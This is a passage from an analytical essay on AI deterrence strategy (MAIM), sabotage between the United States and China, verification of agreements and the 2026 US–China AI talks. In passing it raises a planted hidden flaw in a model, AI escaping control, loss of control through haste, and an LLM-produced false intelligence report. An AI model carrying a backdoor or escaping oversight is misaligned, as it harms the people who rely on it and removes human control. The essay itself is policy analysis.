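The other dispute is about how fast a recursion would move. Abecassis notes that some people expect it to move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce earlier ones. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, based on things easier to monitor, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. He and the defenders of MAIM therefore disagree less about where the line should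 eventually be than about whether threats of sabotage can get governments to agree on it.

No government is known to have warned a rival that it would respond to a recursion with sabotage. If the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter are right, governments may have little time left to give such a warning.

### What a rival could see

Even a clear red line won't deter a rival if nobody can detect when the rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, data centers and computing power. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and none of them shows up in satellite photographs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations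 said it had surprised them. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their best models.

There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China because security at Western companies is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches its own people. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which American analysts can study. But either government could spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

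A state with poor visibility might miss a real bid or see one that does not exist. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to an AI monopoly in any year, and spies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the years when it is close and 10 percent of the years when it isn't. About two alarms in three would then be false. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent, more than four alarms in five would be true.

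American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Officials found the mistake only shortly before the planned operation (Geo News, 2026, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*).

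Biddle's title probably overstates the danger, since boarding one ship might not have led to war. Somebody also caught the error in time. But a boarding party can look inside a container, whereas hackers who disable a data center may never learn whether a recursion was under way there.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. MAIM does not create these dangers, but it could make a false alarm more harmful, because a government that had already planted malware in its rival's data centers could act on the alarm the same day.

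Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help reveal violations. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, yet it needs a successful threat to get the inspections that would reveal them. The state could instead threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in, but he expects states to resist such blackmail.

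A state can still make demands based on suspicion alone. The United States did this with Iraq before the 2003 invasion, based on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A state threatened with sabotage could threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that their sabotage would work. American leaders might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

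Hendrycks and Khoja use the American warnings about cyberattacks as evidence that vague threats can deter, but the warnings also create a problem for their argument. MAIM relies partly on cutting off a data center's electricity by attacking a nearby power plant. If American nuclear threats deter China from attacking American power plants, they also weaken China's threat against American AI.

Missile strikes would be even harder to threaten. According to Delaney, the United States apparently could not tell whether China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, carried conventional or nuclear warheads. A Chinese missile fired at a data center in Indiana might therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack until it landed.

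The number of targets is another obstacle. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker could delay a single company by hitting far fewer, but that would not help China much if several American companies were close to superintelligence.

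Wildeford and Delaney also worry about attribution, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. A commenter defending MAIM on their essay replied that they had confused attacks by AI with attacks on AI projects, and that a missile strike is easy to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage delays a project whoever is responsible. These replies answer most of the objection, but not the risk that the victim blames the wrong country. Russia, for example, could sabotage an American project and make the attack look Chinese.

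Governments may also be unwilling to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as the stakes become clear. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 were a possible sign of change, but the newsletter X-Risk Daily went too far in treating them as one in its headline, *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). Iran was already at war, and the countries it hit had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence that a great power at peace would bomb another's data centers.

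Governments would also have to believe that superintelligence threatened them. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to think the way MAIM assumes. American officials expected to stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. Beijing has since shown more concern. Gunitsky noted in *We're all going to die?* (September 2026) that China's state security minister had written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a minister who fears American hacking tools may respond by strengthening China's networks, without considering an attack on the companies that make the tools.

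Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Somebody is therefore probably preparing to sabotage AI projects. But before ordering an attack, political leaders would have to be convinced that the danger justified a confrontation with a nuclear power.

### Whether sabotage would cost more than stopping

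Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and take the risk.

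The invented numbers from the earlier discussion of denial show how much this matters. There, an AI monopoly was worth 100, the present balance 40 and a failed bid 20, and rivals could deter a bid if they had more than a 75 percent chance of stopping it. If failure leaves the state no worse off than never having tried, a failed bid is worth 40 too. A bid that rivals stop with probability q is then worth

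100(1 − q) + 40q = 100 − 60q

This is more than 40 unless q is 1, so the threat would deter only if sabotage were certain to succeed. If a failed bid is worth 30, the rivals' sabotage would have to succeed about 86 percent of the time for the threat to deter.

A state would probably lose more by having its data centers destroyed than by giving up recursion. It could give up recursion and still use the data centers to build AI by less risky methods, but an attack would destroy chips that it was also using for other work, and it might fall behind while it rebuilt. The RAND objection is therefore weaker against limits on recursion alone than against limits so strict that a state would have to give up most AI development.

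Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods would give that state a reason to choose safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least learn what it intended.

These are real benefits, but if states kept bidding for monopoly and sabotaging one another, the world would be less peaceful than the one MAIM is meant to produce. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, Abecassis often saw American and Chinese players covertly sabotage each other's projects, after which both sides continued more slowly. He had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in such a game, though he called this a limited sample.

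Slowing the leader could still prevent a monopoly if its rivals used the time to catch up. The same reader who defended MAIM suggested that stealing a finished model could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap even though it destroys nothing.

Delaney describes another method that requires little destruction. China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely say that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its weapons or military planning, which would make dominance harder to achieve. A false claim would be easy to make, so the Americans might not believe it, and China could not prove a true one without helping them find the flaw.

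The risk of war could deter a bid much more strongly than the risk of delay. Keep the value of a failed bid at 40, and suppose that attempted sabotage carries a 5 percent chance of a war that the bidder values at −1,000. The bid is then worth

0.95 × (100 − 60q) + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45 − 57q

Sabotage that worked only 9 percent of the time would now be enough to deter the bidder. Abecassis expected MAIM to move in this direction. If delay alone is too weak a threat, states will rely on the danger of wider attacks, which changes deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment. Strategists often consider punishment less stable. The attacker would also suffer in the war, so it would be most reluctant to carry out the threats that would frighten a bidder most.

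All this assumes that leaders weigh the consequences. Abecassis thinks the prospect of losing a huge investment might make a cautious government hold back. But fear of a rival's success might make the same government reckless, or unwilling to interfere with private companies in case doing so lost the race.

### How preparing for sabotage could backfire

According to Mazarr, MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. During the Cold War neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so a government unsure whether it was under attack could wait and retaliate later. MAIM depends on striking first, because a state that waits for better evidence may give its rival time to finish a superintelligence that can block any sabotage.

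Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unhelpful to judge MAIM by MAD's requirements, since MAIM does not depend on retaliation. That answers some of the critics' comparisons, but not this one, because if waiting is dangerous, both sides have a reason to hurry. The leader will want to finish before its rivals are ready to stop it, perhaps by cutting back on safety work, and the rivals will want to act while they still can. Rehman and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack and decides to attack first.

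The leader would also try to protect itself. *Against racing to AGI* warns that closer AI-assisted monitoring may make covert sabotage infeasible. It adds that if projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger from countries with weak AI programmes. They think Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

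Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of computer security for AI companies. Rivals could then see what the companies were doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. An American government seems very unlikely to accept this advice, because weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal the models, and few officials would want to defend that to Congress.

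A state could protect its AI projects more easily by promising to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its projects and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong agreement on red lines and escalation. The reader defending MAIM accepted that a threat of all-out retaliation might work as "effective hardening", though it would be destabilizing. If it did work, China would still have reasons to fear an American monopoly but would no longer have the means to stop it.

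Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states will prepare to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that agreed limits and a gradual escalation ladder would make this less dangerous than a secretive race between heavily hardened projects. This is persuasive if governments are already considering sabotage, but if they aren't, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could start the preparations it was meant to regulate.

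### The combined odds

Even if each of the seven conditions for deterrence is likely to be met, it may be unlikely that all of them are. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be only 21 percent. Each would need a chance of about 91 percent to bring the combined chance to 50 percent.

The conditions are not independent, which raises the chance that all seven hold. Inspections, for instance, would make violations easier to see, red lines clearer and threats more credible. Suppose there is an even chance that governments agree to inspections, and that each condition has a 95 percent chance of being met with inspections and a 65 percent chance without them, so the average is still 80 percent. The chance that all seven hold is then about 70 percent with inspections and 5 percent without, or 37 percent overall.

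This arithmetic treats each condition as either met or not, although a vague red line or a doubtful threat can still deter a little. Some conditions are also much more doubtful than others. Hendrycks and Khoja have largely answered the objections that red lines must be exact and that victims must be able to identify the attacker. They have not shown that a rival would recognise a recursion in time, or that it would risk war with a nuclear power to stop one. The false alarm over the Chinese ship makes timely recognition slightly more doubtful, and nothing that happened in 2026 has removed the doubt about whether a rival would risk war.

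In December 2025 Delaney reviewed the debate and reduced the argument for MAIM to three claims. He wrote about China attacking American AI, but noted that the same logic would apply with the roles reversed.

| Claim | Chance, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China will attack, and delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
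| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The multiplication is correct (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the calculation would be valid even if they weren't, because each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

The second claim requires China to attack and cause a delay of six months, whereas a perfectly successful threat would never have to be carried out. The 25 percent is therefore better understood as the chance that the United States gives in after being attacked. Delaney recognises that Washington might instead foresee the attacks and decide not to race, at least not visibly. Counting that case would make MAIM look more likely to work, but he gives no figure for it.

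He bases the third claim mainly on the public's fear of nuclear war. Americans do not care much about dominating the world with AI, and an agreement that left both countries powerful would satisfy most American aims. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return, since a government frightened enough to attack would also want the race to end. Washington could even present a retreat as a decision about safety. But hawks might treat any concession as a surrender to blackmail, and the United States might continue developing AI in underground data centers.

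Delaney draws two conclusions from the three claims, which critics had often confused with each other. The descriptive conclusion is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that people should try to bring about a slow, joint path to superintelligence, kept in place by the continuing threat of sabotage, because it is the safest path likely to be available. His estimate of 25 percent applies only to the descriptive conclusion.

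He judges the second by comparing three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. The comparison depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States, and how much a slowdown would improve the chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its makers intend.

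Whether MAIM is better than an American race depends heavily on the chance of solving alignment under each, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a future dominated by the United States is worth 100, a shared one 80, and either nuclear war or a failure of alignment 0. If the chance of solving alignment is 50 percent in an American race and 70 percent in a slowdown under MAIM, the race is worth 50 and the slowdown 56 before the risk of war is counted. MAIM is then the better choice only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below about 11 percent. If the chances of solving alignment are instead 20 and 50 percent, the race is worth 20 and the slowdown 40, and MAIM is the better choice if its chance of causing nuclear war is below 50 percent.

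People who disagree about these numbers could still agree on some preparations. Delaney recommends research on how to verify limits on AI development, whether or not one supports MAIM, because any agreement to slow down would need verification.

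## Other ways to reduce the reasons for attack

MAIM tries to make any bid for AI monopoly fail, but it doesn't remove a rival's fears. The table shows other proposals, each of which tries to remove one of the reasons for attacking.

| Approach | What it tries to change | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Fear of how the leader would use its power | Mainly the leader |
| Resilience | The chance that an attack, or an attempt to dominate, would succeed | Each state separately |
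| Verified agreement | The expectation that somebody will gain a monopoly | All the leading AI powers |
| Regular talks | Mistakes about what the other side is doing | All the leading AI powers |

### Promising not to destroy rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to end their existence as states ("trampling"). The promise is narrow, so the United States could still develop AI, grow richer and compete for influence. Patell and Guest think making it would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war.

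The commitment problem makes a leading state's promise of restraint hard to believe. An AI monopoly would change what the state could gain by breaking its word, so its good behaviour today says little about how it would behave then. Its intentions could also change, because governments change and so much power might corrupt them. If each American administration had a 90 percent chance of being restrained, there would be a 59 percent chance that five in a row were.

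Political scientists look for costly signals, meaning actions that a state would take only if it meant what it said. Simply spending money doesn't show a rival that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would be willing to spend just as much. Suppose a restrained leader values its future at 60 if nobody attacks it, an aggressive leader values its future at 100 because it plans to dominate everyone, and an attack would leave either with 20. The restrained leader would pay up to 40 to prevent the attack, and the aggressive one would pay up to 80.

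A penalty that depends on the leader's later behaviour works better. Suppose the leader places assets worth 50 in escrow and forfeits them if it tramples a rival. If trampling would otherwise be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and restraint is worth 60, the forfeit reduces the value of trampling to 50, so the leader will keep its promise. But the assets would have to be worth more than the leader could gain by choosing trampling over restraint, and AI might make that gain enormous. The leader would also have to be unable to take the assets back by force, which is hard to guarantee when it can dominate everyone.

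A public promise similarly puts the leader's reputation at stake. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the breach.

More ambitiously, the leader could make trampling impossible, perhaps because its AI systems lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A modest step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Special chips might also enforce limits on what an AI can do, but they could take several years to develop.

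A full guarantee faces several difficulties:

- Users can often get AI systems to do things that the developers have forbidden.
- Rivals would have to confirm both that the known systems have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply.
- An AI that refused to plan an attack could still help invent a technology that the armed forces could use without it.
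- It could also help build a successor that has no such limits.

Developers could try to build AI that refuses to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. This might stop the developers from correcting their mistakes, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

| Measure | Cost to the leader | How far a frightened rival could believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Private assurances | Almost nothing | Very little |
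| Public promises | Its reputation, if it breaks them | A little |
| Spending that it cannot recover | The money | Very little, since an aggressive leader would pay too |
| Assets in escrow | The assets, if it breaks its promise | Perhaps a good deal, if they are valuable enough and out of its reach |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Some uses of its AI | A little, since it could retrain the model |
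| AI that cannot help to trample anyone | Much useful research, and perhaps the ability to correct the AI | Completely if verified, but nobody knows how to build or verify it |

The most believable measures are therefore the least ready. But Patell and Guest argue that reassurance doesn't have to be complete, because rivals may also doubt the other steps in the case for attacking. In the earlier 40-point example, attacking became worthwhile when the chance of a large loss of power rose above about 26 percent. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 51 percent chance that the United States would get a lasting decisive strategic advantage, and an 80 percent chance that it would then want to destroy them. The chance of both would be 41 percent. If reassurance lowered the second figure to 50 percent, the chance of both would fall to just under 26 percent.

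Several weak measures together might have an effect of that size. Patell and Guest recommend combining them with regular diplomacy, which would also help American officials find out whether anyone believed them. Otherwise, a government that had failed to reassure its rival might learn this only when it was attacked.

In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller adds that rewards, such as joint AI development by American and Chinese companies, can make peace more attractive. Rewards work best if they continue only while both sides behave well. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government has limited influence over this because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investors.

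### Making attacks less useful

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever the transition to AGI brings. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. The paper recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Because the strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, it does not depend on correctly predicting who will reach AGI first, or when.

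Mazarr offers a broader version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and they cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. Each learns as much as it can about the other's progress and about accidents or misuse.
3. The United States keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
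4. It protects its AI industry by dispersing, hiding and defending it, and prepares the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disruption.

Mazarr cares most about the fourth part. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so the main danger is a series of serious incidents rather than a sudden shift in power. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would help whether the cause was a terrorist, a foreign government or an AI that had escaped control. Threatening China's data centers would do little about most of these dangers.

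This plan is weaker if progress is sudden. Mazarr accepts that leaders might think differently if they faced a single, unmistakable threshold. An intelligence recursion could be such a threshold.

The effect of resilience also depends on who has it. If China were confident that its submarines and command networks could survive anything American AI could do, it would have much less to fear from an American lead. But hardening only American data centers would leave that fear in place and, as "Superintelligence Strategy" warns, could provoke an early attack. The United States therefore has an interest in China's nuclear weapons remaining secure, though few American politicians would want to say so.

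Mueller warns in the RAND collection that a state cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack. Mazarr's plan contains a similar conflict, since if either the United States or China hid its projects, the other would find it harder to follow its progress. Some measures avoid these conflicts. For example, being able to trace a cyberattack to its source discourages attackers without threatening anyone else.

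### Whether both sides would prefer not to race

An agreement not to build superintelligence would remove the expected shift in power itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their view, people who favour racing misunderstand this when they assume, as they often do, that an agreement would fail because each side would cheat. That assumption fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

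The table shows what one state gets in each game. The figures for the trust dilemma are Katzke and Futerman's, and only one figure is different in the prisoner's dilemma.

| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 10 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 2 | 12 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |

(Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone and the 0 to the one that races alone. This seems to be a slip, because holding back would then always be better and there would be no dilemma.)

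In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 12 instead of 10 by racing if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10 each by holding back. In the trust dilemma, racing against a state that holds back brings only 2, so a state will hold back if it expects the other to. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

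Very little trust is needed with these numbers. If t is the chance that the other state will hold back, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth

2t + 1(1 − t) = 1 + t

Holding back is better when trust, t, is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. It would be 20 percent if racing alone were worth 6, and 50 percent if it were worth 9. At 10 or more, even complete trust would not be a reason to hold back.

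Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worth so little because it could lead to war, to loss of control, or to a small group using superintelligence to seize power at home. A government that took these dangers less seriously would be playing a different game. In another of their examples, the United States is 90 percent confident that it can control a superintelligence and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. They treat losing control and being at China's mercy as equally bad. Racing then carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and holding back carries a 20 percent chance, so the United States races even though it thinks China will probably hold back. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Counting the risk of war would lower that threshold, but the example shows that a trust dilemma can still require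 a great deal of trust.

Verification can make an agreement work even if the states begin in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other state will start racing as soon as it catches a cheat, leaving both with 1. If v is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

12(1 − v) + 1v = 12 − 11v

This is less than 10 if v is above 18 percent. If a monopoly were worth 100 instead of 12, v would have to be above 91 percent. Inspectors would also have to catch the cheat early enough for the other state to catch up, and a fast recursion might not leave enough time for that.

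Root reaches a less hopeful result. He first models the race between the United States and China as a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. The danger grows when he adds "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of striking first. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating. One possible explanation is that a player who expects to win for good need not fear punishment in later rounds.

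Root finds a possible way out when he adds to his analysis the dangers that both states share. Katzke and Futerman include such dangers from the beginning, so the two analyses are closer than they look. Both imply that governments are more likely to cooperate if they believe that even winning the race could ruin them.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that classic arms control can work for AGI. They argue in the RAND collection that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement without exposing its other secrets. This is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian uses and when the technology is not part of everything else a country does. Nuclear power meets the second condition, since an inspector at a power plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

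AI fails both tests, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model might plan civilian deliveries or military ones. To confirm that it had no forbidden use, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the same theory, including earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe, and agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail. But they think enormous data centers would distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, and that states would not depend on a technology that did not exist yet. States could protect their secrets by keeping these data centers separate from the computers that run military AI. Verification would become harder if better algorithms or training across many sites removed the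 need for huge data centers.

Katzke and Futerman are probably right that very large concentrations of chips are easier to monitor than AI in general. But they may underestimate how closely a superintelligence project would be tied to ordinary business. Satellite images cannot show whether a company is using its chips to serve customers or to train its next model. An agreement could more easily limit the size of data centers than the kind of research done inside them.

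Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of a treaty limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as running it on separate networks and distinct hardware or giving it digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts, avoid exclusion from valuable markets or get help with the cost of complying.

Vaynman and Volpe find a precedent in rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Nobody had set out to help inspectors, but the two had become easy to tell apart because governments wanted different things from them.

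A cartel might prevent some false alarms, but it would do little to reduce the fear of an AI monopoly. A rival could be just as afraid of a civilian superintelligence, which might design weapons or be put to military use later. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so that no one gets a decisive lead. If they are right, there is much less reason for a preventive attack.

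### When an agreement needs force

An agreement might lead to attacks if its members had to enforce it. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Katzke and Futerman quote his advice that if a country outside the agreement builds a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to fear a violation more than a shooting war.

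Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be necessary. They argue that if leaders understand that a race would be disastrous for everyone, nobody will want to start one, and the prospect of conflict will deter anyone who does. This is convincing for governments that share their view of the danger. But the government most likely to need deterring is one that thinks superintelligence is easy to control, because it may see much to gain and little risk.

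Bombing a data center to enforce a treaty differs from a unilateral preventive attack because the attackers have accepted the same limits themselves, as in the draft treaty discussed earlier. The target also knows the rule in advance and can avoid attack by obeying it. Other governments can examine the evidence before anyone acts, which makes it less likely that one frightened state will bomb an ordinary commercial data center by mistake.

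These differences are clearest if the target has signed the treaty and agreed to its penalties. Yudkowsky's example concerns a country that has not signed, which would have broken no promise and would have the same missiles to retaliate with. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. A treaty could not easily change that for states that had never agreed to it.

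The strikes on Iran in June 2025 show that the two kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart. Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb, so Israel and the United States could present themselves as defending a rule. But both had nuclear weapons, Israel had never signed the treaty, and the UN Security Council had not authorised the strikes.

Force would also be much easier to use against a small country than against the United States or China. If either of those two broke an agreement, bombing its data centers could start a nuclear war, so the other would probably resume its own AI project first, perhaps along with sanctions or sabotage. For the great powers, the main penalty for cheating would therefore be a return to the AI race.

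### American and Chinese talks since May 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed to limit it. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* saw uncertain promise in the new channels for dialogue that came out of the May 2026 Beijing summit.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for the next summit. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an Associated Press story, that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

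Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments formally established the AI dialogue, agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and planned another round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and describes the summit as having produced no major breakthroughs.

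The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but they are less specific than the name suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. China's official statement calls the talks an AI dialogue.

Bessent said in a speech on the 10th that he expected the two sides to use the November talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would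 happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stresses their disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control. Both accounts could be accurate if the guardrails are few and voluntary.

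An incident channel could still prevent a mistaken attack. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company by accident, Beijing could warn Washington before anyone took it for sabotage. A government could also use the channel to ask about a suspected recursion, though it could not check the answer. Nothing reported from the three summits provides for inspections, limits automated AI research or rules out attacks on AI projects.

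Each government's actions elsewhere can also undermine the talks. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. In the RAND collection, Mueller advises expecting rivals to believe actions over words when the two conflict. Chinese leaders who already suspect a bid for monopoly could easily read the chip restrictions as part of one.

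## Whether the bid is more dangerous than the monopoly

Nothing in the American and Chinese talks so far rules out a bid for AI monopoly, so it matters how bad a bid would be. While the bid was under way, it could provoke a war, and haste could make the bidder lose control of its AI. If the bid succeeded, the monopolist could abuse its power, perhaps permanently, because nobody would be strong enough to remove it.

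Arguments about the AI race often conflate the danger of bidding for a monopoly with the danger of the monopoly itself. Someone who would be content to live under an American monopoly may still think the attempt to get one is too risky, and others may fear permanent tyranny enough to oppose a monopoly even if it came about peacefully.

### The comparison as a sum

Misrule by a monopolist can happen only if a bid succeeds, so its chance has to be multiplied by the chance of success. The bid is more dangerous than the monopoly if

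(chance of war × harm of war) + (chance of lost control × harm of lost control) > chance of success × chance of misrule × harm of misrule

The numbers below are invented. Harm is on a scale where human extinction is 100, and misrule means a lasting tyranny.

| Danger | Chance | Harm | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| War during the bid | 15% | 30 | 4.5 |
| Loss of control through haste | 10% | 100 | 10 |
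| Misrule after success | 40% × 30% = 12% | 60 | 7.2 |

War and loss of control add up to 14.5, about twice the figure for misrule, so here the bid is more dangerous than the monopoly. But if the chance of losing control is 2 percent instead of 10, they add up to 6.5, and the monopoly is more dangerous. The two are equally dangerous when that chance is 2.7 percent. Two people could therefore agree about China, nuclear war and the American government, and still disagree about the bid because one of them thinks AI is easier to control.

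Nobody knows the chance of losing control of AI well enough to say whether the bid is more dangerous than the monopoly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat.

People also weigh the harms differently. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. But even if permanent tyranny were exactly as bad as extinction, the table's figure for misrule would be only 12, still below 14.5. Tyranny would have to be about a fifth worse than extinction to change the answer.

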